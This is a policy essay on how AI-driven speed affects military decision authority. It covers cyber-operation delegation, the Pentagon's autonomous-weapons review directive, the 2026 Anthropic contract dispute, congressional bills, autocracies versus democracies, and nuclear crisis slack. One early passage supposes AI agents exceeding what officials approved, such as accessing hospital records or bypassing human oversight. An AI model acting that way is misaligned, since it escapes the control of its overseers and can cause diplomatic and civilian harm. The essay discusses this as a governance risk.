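AI could change the number of operations more than the speed of each one. Preparing an intrusion can take skilled people months, and their shortage limits how much Cyber Command can do. Otto quotes Sutton as saying that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply". In testimony, Sutton proposes automating lower-risk work so specialists can concentrate on the hardest tasks. Rudd says that some of Cyber Command's AI pilot projects already affect operations.

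AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, could do much of the preparation in far less time and work on many targets at once. Preparation has taken months, which has also given lawyers and diplomats time to object. If it takes an afternoon, most of that opportunity will disappear unless leaders deliberately preserve it.

More operations also mean more requests for approval. If one in a hundred of the 2025 missions had needed the president's decision, there would have been about 80 requests that year, or one every four or five days. With ten times as many missions, there would be about two a day. The White House could respond by approving whole campaigns at once or by delegating more, and either would leave the president knowing less about each operation. The August memorandum already directs the programme to use automation where appropriate, and the two directors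 who have to read every proposal will also have more to read.

An agent may also go beyond what an official approved, for example if it finds hospital records on a target network and has no instruction to stop and ask. Cooper and Chertoff warn companies that they could face serious liability if agents bypass their limits or human oversight, because the agents would then be acting outside government supervision. In a military operation the damage might be diplomatic, because a foreign government could find it hard to believe that nobody ordered the intrusion.

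### How far the case applies to armed conflict

The cyber case shows that a president can delegate authority in stages, keep some decisions and later add reporting requirements. Cyber Command's leaders say the delegation made the command much more active, and there is little reason to doubt them. However, outsiders cannot check Hartman's claim of a "tenfold" increase without a starting figure.

The case offers much less evidence about whether fast fighting forces leaders to delegate. Directive 20 already let the defence secretary respond to an urgent attack. Memorandum 13 mainly removed meetings in which other agencies could delay operations that the United States wanted to start. "Time-sensitive" in this setting can mean that a server will move next week. The case also offers little evidence about letting software decide, because people have approved these operations throughout, and the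 dispute has been over which people should do so.

Mistakes in cyber operations are also unusually easy to limit or repair. Lin points out that an attacker can largely choose how strong the effect will be, down to almost nothing, and engineers can often restore a disrupted network. Nobody can adjust a missile strike that way or undo it. A government that delegated authority over missile strikes because of its experience with cyber operations would be relying on a record in which most mistakes probably did little lasting harm.

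Taking authority back also proved hard. Biden's White House tried to do so when it had no war to manage, and it gained little more than a right to be told the Pentagon's reasons. A president in the middle of a crisis would probably recover even less, since officers would have built their plans around the authority the memorandum gave them.

The boundary between the two kinds of operation is fading. Sutton wants the military to use cyber tools to deny an enemy data as American forces enter a physical fight. If Cyber Command shut down a country's air defence network an hour before a strike that the president was still considering, that country might expect the strike and respond. Permission to disrupt a hacker's server shouldn't extend to such an operation, but only people cleared to read Memorandum 13 and the orders under it can know whether it does.

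## Senior approval of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon publishes its rules for autonomous weapons, unlike its rules for delegated cyber operations, which it keeps secret. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires top officials to approve certain weapons before anyone develops them and again before the forces receive them. This senior review takes place long before the fighting, so a fast war doesn't leave officials less time for it. But the officials approve a type of weapon, and other people decide later where and against whom to use it.

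### Who approves, and what they check

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three officials to agree before a weapon enters formal development and three to agree before it is fielded. At the first stage, they are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official. The under secretaries are civilians whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, while the vice chairman is the country's second-highest-ranking officer. Any of the three officials at either stage can stop a weapon, but neither the president nor the defence secretary has to review the proposal.

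At the first stage, the officials check that the design limits the risk to people and objects the weapon isn't meant to hit, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they check crew training, the results of tests under realistic conditions, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it acts in unintended ways. A prototype that forces use in real operations counts as fielded, so a service can't avoid the second approval by calling a weapon an experiment.

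At both stages, the weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with the weapon and the circumstances. The directive doesn't define the phrase or set a minimum level below which the officials must refuse approval.

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment
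- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two conditions
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The directive doesn't apply to mines or autonomous cyber tools. It also binds only the Defense Department, so it wouldn't cover a CIA drone.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define "urgent" or specify when a waiver expires. A weapon granted a waiver would still need testing and a legal review, but it wouldn't need the approval of three officials, any of whom could otherwise have refused it.

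Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty against weapons that operate without meaningful human control, has criticised the Pentagon for allowing such weapons and for keeping the waiver. The Pentagon says it never meant the directive as a ban. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office that handles requests for review, called the 2023 text "not a major policy change" and told reporters that it prohibited no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. These statements explain the directive's purpose but don't address the objection to the waiver.

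### Two weapons on the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. The examples below apply it to a new missile defence system on a crewed warship and to a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself.

| Question | Ship's missile defence | Vehicle-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier review cover it, or will it work only semi-autonomously? | No | No |
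| Does it defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, under supervision? | Yes | No |
| Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under supervision? | Not needed | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | Not needed | No |
| Result | Ordinary purchasing rules apply | Senior review, before development and before fielding |

The exemption for crewed ships suits the ship's missile defence, but it shouldn't cover an uncrewed boat that chases and sinks the vessel behind the attack, because pursuit goes beyond interception. However, the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massed. A service might argue that its boat sank a patrol boat in self-defence, although the patrol boat's crew would make it hard to describe the target as mere equipment. The service must record why it considers a weapon exempt,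 but the three senior officials don't have to confirm its reasoning.

The drone is semi-autonomous if the operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks, but autonomous if told to attack any tank of a certain model, because a model of tank is not a "specific target group" under the directive. Wesley and Poynton describe a one-hour permission to attack enemy armoured vehicles, and a drone given that permission would therefore need to have passed senior review. A drone that can work both ways also needs review, and commanders must get approval before modifying an exempt weapon to operate autonomously.

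### Approving a weapon is not approving a war

Suppose the officials approve a drone in 2027 for hunting armoured vehicles in open desert. Two years later, a president could send it into a war that none of them had foreseen. The directive requires a new review only if the drone's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's likely countermeasures, differ so much that the old approval no longer fits. Using the drone in a crowded city would probably require a new review. It could probably be sent to a similar desert in another country without one, although an elected leader would care a great deal about which country it was sent to.

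The approval criteria don't cover whether Congress has authorized a war or whether an attack might draw in a neighbouring country. Political leaders must deal with those questions separately, for example by stating in the rules of engagement which approved weapons may operate in a particular war. Senior review does give civilians some control over which weapons will be available. If the under secretary for policy refuses to approve a weapon that strikes back by itself, no commander can use it in a crisis unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver.

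Speed also affects the review through software updates. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that AI models work better after retraining on recent battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. If testing takes eight weeks and the supplier retrains the model every week, the officials will approve software that is eight versions old. Even a small change in the training data can alter a model's behaviour, so someone has to judge whether each new version is "substantially" different. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review can run alongside development. That could save time, but an adviser who helped design a weapon may find it harder to object to it later.

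The Pentagon has said little in public about how often senior review happens. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked again, nine months after the rewrite, whether any autonomous weapon had been assessed, the department did not say. If reviews are rare, designers may be keeping their weapons within the exemptions, which would mean the policy is affecting design, or the services may be interpreting the exemptions generously. Congress has since required yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, so some members should know more than the public does.

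### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, tried to keep its own limits on how the military used Claude. The Pentagon's use of AI in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro caused tension over the company's contract terms on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). When Anthropic refused to drop those terms, the administration told agencies to stop using Claude. It also began cancelling the company's federal contracts and labelled it a "supply chain risk", according to Freedberg's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits and won a preliminary injunction in March, but the litigation was still going on in June.

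Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that it was undemocratic for a company to limit how the military uses AI. He had a point, since nobody elected Anthropic, and a supplier able to disable software during a war would have a kind of veto over operations. But the government can refuse a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere. Anthropic's terms became so important partly because Congress had not settled by law when the military may use AI in autonomous weapons.

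### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though exceptions of up to a year are allowed. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Freedberg there was "absolutely no question" that it came from the dispute.

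The memorandum also gave the defence secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews of the directive after that. It leaves open whether senior review should change. The memorandum's general policy calls both for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable and controllable, so officials could use it to justify either a shorter senior review or stricter testing.

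A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six questions about the update. Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, how the Pentagon was balancing quick adoption against enemy attempts to manipulate the weapons, and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, whether adversaries might use accidents to get American forces expelled, and who was responsible for reducing civilian harm. Gallego wanted answers by June 26 but had received none about a week after sending the letter, when he spoke to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

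A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require this. If the Pentagon wants such a requirement, the update would be an obvious place to add it.

The Pentagon had not published an updated directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. On September 23, Wood and Hamilton were still treating revision as a proposal and working from the 2023 text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. A law passed in 2023 requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress should learn of any change before the public does.

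Hegseth has changed other review procedures by memo in the meantime. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo dated November 5 that directs officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo also sends completed legal reviews through a different lawyer than the version issued about five weeks earlier did. Officials have good reason to hurry when drones are flying over American bases, but a reviewer who must record every delay and has no duty to record haste will feel pressure to approve.

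### A command for autonomous warfare

On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have "service-like authorities", and that Hegseth wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. The Pentagon intends to establish the command by October 1, 2027, but needs legislation to do so fully.

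An internal Pentagon memo of November 30 set a deadline of January 7 for sending Trump a nominee to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that, under the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't legislate. The Pentagon is therefore preparing to build at least part of the command without a vote in Congress.

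A single command could make oversight easier, because Congress would have one commander to question instead of several services. But the command's leaders would be judged on how quickly they get drones to the troops, so they would have a reason to see senior review as an obstacle. The public announcements don't say whether the command would have any part in that review.

### Two proposals in Congress

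In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the 2027 defence act, the annual bill that sets military policy. The Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Liang reports that the draft would write the existing senior review into law and require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Operators would need a way to intervene, weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect data on failures and near misses. The draft also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

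The draft would also prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is its clearest limit, but it is narrow. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out of the draft. A president could still have six minutes to decide based on an AI system's assessment that missiles were on their way.

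A separate House bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (H.R. 9729), has sponsors from both parties. According to Small Wars Journal, it would apply to AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous weapons, and would require the Pentagon to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force.

| | Senate committee's draft | H.R. 9729 |
|---|---|---|
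| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and a way to intervene | Human command responsibility, with oversight, approval or a human in the loop for intentionally lethal uses |
| Checks | Senior review, testing and records of target selection | Confirmation of AI-generated targets by a non-AI source for five years |
| Exemptions | Probably those in the directive, since it would codify the existing review | Missile defence |
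| Status | Approved in committee on June 10, but not by the full Senate as of October 15 | Introduced on July 16 and referred to the House Armed Services Committee |

H.R. 9729 seems stricter. Its lead sponsor, Don Beyer, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) that it would ensure a human "always remains in the loop". But the word "or" in the bill's text allows "oversight" as an alternative, so a weapon that chose its own targets while someone watched might comply.

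Checking targets against a second source is a more concrete safeguard, and it would slow down target lists that software produces by the hundred. But it might not have saved the school in Minab. The outdated database that reportedly supplied the coordinates was a non-AI source, so the target would have seemed valid to an officer who checked it against that database.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence act would instead make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover some of the decision-support software it now leaves out. Such software has probably influenced recent wars more than fully autonomous weapons have.

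By October 15 the full House had passed its version of the act, but the Senate had only its committee's draft, as Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. No agreed final text was public by early December, and there was no sign of further action on H.R. 9729. Both bills will die if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January.

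### Would a statute control more?

A president can use one sentence in a memorandum to order the directive rewritten, as Trump did in June. If a statute required senior review, removing the requirement would take another act of Congress. The annual defence act is also harder for a president to block than a resolution against a war. Congress overrode Trump's veto of one such act in January 2021, but it has not overridden a veto on war powers since 1973, when it passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's.

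The benefit depends on what the statute requires. If Congress only copies "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, the Pentagon's lawyers will still decide what the phrase means, much as presidents' lawyers have decided what counts as "hostilities". Courts may be just as reluctant to get involved. Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he said Congress could make a difference by putting the human role in decisions to use force into law. Congress would need to describe that role more precisely than the Senate draft does.

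Requirements are more likely to work if outsiders can check them. Congress can tell whether a report arrived on time, whether three named officials signed an approval and whether a weapon keeps the records the law requires. Congress also has to fund these checks. The Senate draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to Liang.

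A statute can also become outdated. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that new technology could overtake a policy within six months. This is a good reason to keep detailed test standards in a directive rather than a statute, but it is not a good reason to keep the duties to hold a review and to tell Congress about a waiver out of the statute. Congress also passes a defence act every year, so it can regularly correct the law.

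Even a strong version of the Senate's review would leave the president free to send an approved weapon into a new war. Congress could control that decision only when it authorizes or funds a particular war.

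## Whether speed favours authoritarian governments

Faster fighting might favour authoritarian governments, because an autocrat can order an attack without asking anyone. Legislative votes and legal reviews look like a greater disadvantage if a rival has neither. This worry predates AI. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1835 that a democracy struggles to act in secret or keep to a plan. According to *Democracy and Victory* (Desch 2002), John F. Kennedy thought democracy was at a disadvantage against a system built primarily for war.

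Applied to AI, the argument adds three steps to Tocqueville's point about public consent. The first is that autocrats also face fewer legal reviews. Marwala's essay for the United Nations University describes law and democratic oversight as slow by design. The second is that autocrats will therefore hand more decisions to machines. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, suggests that China's army, the PLA, may be tempted to use decision software in place of its inexperienced officers. The third is that the side that delegates faster wins. Keith Dear of Fujitsu implied this when he warned that keeping a human in the loop would mean choosing to lose. Each of these writers defends only part of the argument.

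### Votes and reviews

Democratic leaders often go to war without a legislative vote too. Trump did so against Iran in 2026, and British prime ministers did so in Syria in 2018 and Yemen in 2024. Germany requires parliamentary approval, but its government can act first when danger is imminent. An autocrat therefore cannot start a war much faster than an American president. He has a larger advantage once the war has begun, because no legislature can refuse him money and voters cannot punish his party in a free election.

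Legal review also delays fighting less than proponents of the argument assume. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war even with legal review in place, and senior officials review new weapons long before any fighting. Autocracies also have their own reviews, which check for loyalty rather than legality.

### Why a frightened ruler delegates less

A ruler who faces no outside checks may still distrust his officers. Talmadge (2016) argues in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* that rulers who fear a coup will accept a weaker army to prevent one. They pass over officers who have proved themselves in combat, restrict realistic training, make headquarters approve even tactical decisions, and keep units from sharing information. They give priority to preventing coups because a coup can remove them in a day, while most other threats leave some time to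 respond.

A ruler who won't let a colonel move a battalion without permission is unlikely to let that colonel launch a drone swarm that picks its own targets. But Talmadge does not expect every autocracy to behave this way. Single-party states with strong institutions should face few coups. North Vietnam, one such state, promoted army officers on merit and let field commanders make decisions. Rulers can also change course. Stalin purged his officer corps in the late 1930s but allowed more professional practices once Germany became the greater danger.

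Because Iran had delegated authority, its units could keep fighting without central direction in 2026, but its civilian negotiators could not control the Revolutionary Guards during the April ceasefire.

### Party control and AI in China

China is hard to place in Talmadge's scheme. It is a single-party state with strong institutions, but its leader, Xi Jinping, has removed most of his top commanders. Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, reports that by August only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, were filled, one by Xi and the other by an officer from the disciplinary service who had never commanded troops in the field.

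The PLA also divides authority within each unit. In *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (2026), Yuhan Lim, a major in Singapore's army, explains that party committees decide major issues collectively from the regiment upwards. The commander shares authority equally with a political commissar, who usually serves as the committee's secretary. Critics say this slows decisions and leaves no clear way to settle a disagreement between the two. The China analyst Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that this arrangement may hinder rapid decisions with AI.

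However, the commander may decide alone in an emergency and report to the committee afterwards. The system might therefore slow a planned offensive without slowing missile defence, although the rule doesn't clearly define "emergency". Commissars don't necessarily hinder fighting either. During a clash with Vietnamese forces in 1988, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* took over the ship's operations from the captain. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) describes a continuing debate among specialists over whether the army's role in protecting party rule limits its ability to fight.

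Official Chinese statements give AI a supporting role. Jaehwan Lim searched more than 145,000 articles in the PLA's newspaper for claims that a human commander keeps final authority over operations that use AI. Such claims rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. In these articles, software sorts data and drafts options, and commanders may give machines limited autonomy while keeping the power to intervene. Lim counted keywords in an official newspaper, so the result shows what the army will say publicly rather than what officers believe. In November 2024, Xi also agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

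The PLA's purchasing suggests greater ambitions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI-related products from 2023 and 2024. Some were for software to predict political events or help commanders plan a response. Another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments, and the documents don't show which products worked. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want decision software partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgement.

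The official position and the purchases could be compatible, because a commander can formally keep final authority while software does nearly all the analysis. But Xi's distrust of officers gives him a reason to automate their decisions, and no reason to give up his own. China could therefore automate much of a battle while keeping tight political control over whether to start one.

### Do democracies lose wars?

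*Democracies at War* (Reiter and Stam, 2002) examined wars from 1816 onward and found that democracies won about 80 percent of theirs, which suggests that slow, public decisions are not a serious handicap. The book proposes two main causes: elected leaders start only wars they expect to win because they fear losing office after a defeat, and democratic soldiers fight with more initiative and better leadership. *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (Reiter, 2010) adds that open debate and candid officers give elected leaders better information about their chances of winning.

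Desch challenged both the count and the explanation. Using current versions of the same databases, Desch found that the more democratic side had won 36 of 51 usable wars, or 71 percent. But many were poor tests because one side was far stronger, cared much more about the outcome, or had a powerful autocratic ally. For example, the Second World War in Europe counts as a democratic victory, although Germany suffered about three quarters of its casualties on the eastern front, against the Soviet Union. Desch judged only 21 wars to be fair tests, and the more democratic side won 12 of them. If each side had an even chance of winning, the more democratic side would win at least 12 about a third of the time, but with so few cases, a real democratic advantage could also go undetected.

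Wealth and safe borders may also make countries both more likely to be democracies and more likely to win wars. Britain has won 81 percent of its wars since 1648, long before it became a democracy, compared with 58 percent for France. Reiter and Stam themselves found that very autocratic states did well in war and that governments between autocracy and democracy tended to lose. That pattern fits Talmadge's emphasis on strong institutions at least as well as it fits an advantage for democracy.

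*How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (Downes, 2009) found that democracies' advantage in winning wars was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included draws. It also argued that President Johnson escalated in Vietnam knowing that a costly stalemate was likely, partly because he feared that withdrawal would wreck his domestic programme. Reiter replied that the case partly supports the theory, because Johnson's advisers gave him a realistic estimate and the public shared it but thought the stakes justified the risk. This is a fair defence of the claim that democratic leaders are well informed, but it weakens the simpler claim that elected leaders choose only wars they expect to win.

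This research's findings about the choice to start a war are the most likely to apply to machine-speed fighting, because governments usually have weeks or months to make that choice, however fast the fighting will be. Research that Reiter cites also found that democracies fight shorter wars, so a short war isn't obviously bad for them. But "short" here means weeks or months, and none of these databases covers fighting in which machines made most of the decisions.

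Other parts of the theory may not apply. Soldiers' initiative matters less if software does more of the fighting, and leaders have less reason to fear voters if a drone campaign kills none of their own troops. If an automatic response starts a war, nobody has carefully chosen to fight it. Reiter identifies secrecy as an unsolved problem, because a leader who plans an attack in secret loses much of the debate that might have exposed a mistake. The American strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the raid in Venezuela both began without a public debate in Congress, so the United States may have given up some of its advantage in those cases.

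### What the ruler hears

An autocrat may decide quickly but on worse information. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that machine learning appeals to autocrats because it seems to offer a way to learn what people think without the risks of open debate. But if the data reflect censorship and official ideology, the software may reinforce the ruler's existing beliefs without anyone at the top noticing. They write mainly about governing a population, and they also think AI harms democracies by spreading disinformation.

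The same thing could happen with military reports. Suppose ten brigades are each 60 percent ready for war but all report 80 percent to please their superiors. Software that averages the reports will put readiness at 80 percent, and more such reports won't correct the figure, because averaging removes random errors but not exaggeration that every brigade has the same reason to make.

Repression can make a dictator's decisions worse over time. In the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression protects a dictator for now but makes the consequences of losing power later worse. The dictator therefore values loyalty more and competence less, which makes bad decisions more likely. The model shows how a calculating ruler could end up misinformed, but not how often this happens. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) warns that filtered reports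 and overreliance on AI could lead Xi to misjudge a war over Taiwan.

Jaehwan Lim distinguishes between systems that learn from sensors and systems that depend on human reports. Fear of a superior doesn't alter a radar signal, so China's targeting and submarine tracking could work well. Software that estimates whether the army is ready for an invasion is much more vulnerable because it relies on what units report. China's leaders know that units lie, since disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Yet Lim found no article in the PLA's newspaper that connected the political pressure to misreport with the data that military AI learns from. Editors may be unable to print that criticism, but if officers can't discuss the problem, they can't correct it openly.

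Democracies also feed bad information into their systems. The reportedly outdated American record of the Minab school is one example, and Reiter acknowledges that weak evidence on Iraqi weapons was not properly debated before the 2003 invasion. But in a democracy, journalists, opposition politicians and courts can expose such errors without the ruler's permission, though they usually do so after the attack.

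### Commanding without the generals

AI might instead help a suspicious ruler rely less on his officers. Probasco and colleagues note that decision software can centralise command and coordinate many weapons at once, and NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that China's leaders might turn to AI to overcome disloyalty. A ruler could watch sensor data directly instead of trusting a general's summary, and a drone can't join a coup by itself. Autonomous weapons also wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd, the way soldiers sometimes do, and Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) raises the possibility that authoritarian regimes would use them for repression at home.

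If software gave a ruler less reason to fear his army, he could let it train properly, which could weaken Talmadge's argument. But Talmadge points out that rulers with large parallel forces, such as Iran's Revolutionary Guards, usually take other precautions against coups. The ruler would also have new reason to fear the people who maintain the software and control access to it.

Direct command has practical limits too. A ruler could not personally review 1,000 targets in a day any more than an American defence secretary could. He could approve categories of target instead, but then he would depend on whoever wrote the categories and checked the data. Central command also fails when the enemy cuts communications, unless the ruler has already allowed distant units or weapons to act alone. A ruler worried about disloyalty would be especially reluctant to allow this.

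### Which governments gain

In missile defence, the type of government hardly matters, because democracies and autocracies both already let crews or machines respond within seconds. A wealthy autocracy may gain more from cheap autonomous weapons if its troops are poorly trained. In a long campaign, the advantage probably goes to governments that trust their officers and hear bad news from them. These include many democracies and some single-party states, but not dictatorships organised mainly to prevent coups.

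An autocrat can begin a planned war with less political resistance, but is more likely to misjudge his chances. A democracy is better at judging its chances only if its leaders let others question the plan. If an American president decides in secret with a few loyal advisers, the country can act as fast as an autocracy but loses much of that advantage.

### How the belief affects democracies

The belief that authoritarian governments have an advantage can weaken democratic checks even if the advantage is small. Probasco and colleagues use China's short deadlines to argue for faster American purchasing. *China's AI Arsenal*, by the same three researchers, calls for more urgent prototyping but also for better training and more reliable systems. It notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered a "wartime approach to blockers" that delay military AI.

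Rivalry with China has been used publicly as an argument for buying weapons faster, but there is little public evidence that it caused the loss of any particular check on war. The June 2026 memorandum that ordered a rewrite of the autonomous weapons directive was prompted largely by the dispute with Anthropic, and presidents were avoiding votes in Congress long before China had military AI.

Some changes would do little harm, such as shortening contracting rules, which doesn't stop an officer from questioning a target. But cutting the staff who protect civilians removes people who might object, and Hegseth's counter-drone memo discourages officials from delaying a request. If officers learn that raising a problem will hurt their careers, American commanders could start receiving the kind of false reports that China's disciplinary rules are meant to stop.

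## Building time back into crisis decisions

Governments that fear falling behind a rival tend to remove delays from military decisions. Several proposals would put some of them back by adding slack, which is time or a required extra step that a government builds into a decision process so that people can reconsider.

| What the measure does | Examples | Can one government do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
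| Lengthens warning | Better sensors, shared early-warning data | Sensors yes, sharing no |
| Removes the need to hurry | Forces that survive a first strike, lower alert levels | Yes, though the rival's reaction affects how well it works |
| Adds a required step | A second official, a legal review, a legislature's consent to using nuclear weapons first | Yes |
| Pauses both sides | Hotlines, notice of missile launches, agreed distances between autonomous forces | Only the giving of notice |

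### When another minute is worth it

Waiting gives people a chance to catch a mistake, but it may also cost them something. A leader should therefore keep waiting as long as this holds for the next minute:

> expected harm avoided by catching an error > expected loss from the delay

Suppose a warning system reports incoming missiles, and that launching in response to a false alarm would cause 1,000 units of harm. The first minute of checking has an 8 percent chance of exposing a false alarm, so it avoids 80 units of expected harm. If the checks find nothing, each further minute is half as likely to expose one as the minute before. Country A keeps its missiles on hidden submarines, so each minute of waiting adds only 1 unit of expected harm. Country B keeps its missiles in silos that the enemy can destroy, which raises the figure to 30. These numbers are all invented.

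| Extra minute | Chance of exposing a false alarm | Expected harm avoided | Country A (loses 1) | Country B (loses 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 80 | Wait | Wait |
| 2 | 4% | 40 | Wait | Wait |
| 3 | 2% | 20 | Wait | Act |
| 4 | 1% | 10 | Wait | |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5 | Wait | |
| 6 | 0.25% | 2.5 | Wait | |
| 7 | 0.125% | 1.25 | Wait | |
| 8 | 0.0625% | 0.625 | Act | |

Country B acts after two minutes, when there is still about a 4 percent chance that more checking would have exposed a false alarm. Country A acts after seven minutes, when that chance is about 0.1 percent. Their sensors are equally good and their leaders equally careful. If Country A lost almost nothing by waiting, it could wait to see whether anything exploded.

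Weighing each minute of delay separately can mislead when the useful evidence arrives all at once. Suppose instead that Country B will learn nothing for four minutes, and that a radar report will then have a 15 percent chance of exposing a false alarm. The full wait adds 120 units of expected loss and avoids 150, so Country B should wait, even though each minute before the report looks wasted when judged alone.

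No president could measure these quantities during an alarm, so the rule is more useful in peacetime, for seeing what each policy would change. Better sensors let leaders learn more from each minute of checking, and survivable forces reduce what they risk losing while they wait. A required step stops a frightened leader from acting too early. How to weigh a mistaken war against the loss of some missiles is a political judgement that leaders can make years before a crisis.

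### Forces that can afford to wait

Of the nuclear powers that keep submarines on permanent patrol, Britain has built the most time into launch decisions. Since 1998 its patrolling submarine has normally been at several days' notice to fire, because the government expects it to survive even if London is destroyed.

The largest reduction in alert levels came without a treaty. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American strategic bombers off alert, along with 450 missiles that were due for retirement. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Both countries still kept their newer silo missiles ready to launch within minutes. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check that the other had complied, and the change added almost no time to a launch because crews could quickly restore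 the targets.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* urges nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A deeper change, such as storing warheads away from their missiles, would rule out a launch within minutes. But a government that returned its warheads to the missiles during a crisis might appear to be preparing an attack, and its rival would have a reason to return its own faster. This danger is smaller if each side also has forces it doesn't need to put back on alert.

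AI could undo some of this security. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that AI-based intelligence may make missiles and nuclear submarines much easier to locate. In the example above, Country A would start to resemble Country B. No government is known to be able to track another's missile submarines reliably, but a government that merely feared its own could be tracked might put its forces on higher alert.

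Automation has also been used to make waiting safer. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand". If leaders activated it in a crisis, and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it reduced the pressure to launch on a warning alone, because retaliation no longer depended on the leaders surviving. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats Perimeter as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggests that full automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Both views seem right. Perimeter made it safer for Soviet leaders to wait, but it also created a risk that an accident could be treated as a war.

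### Does AI give leaders more time?

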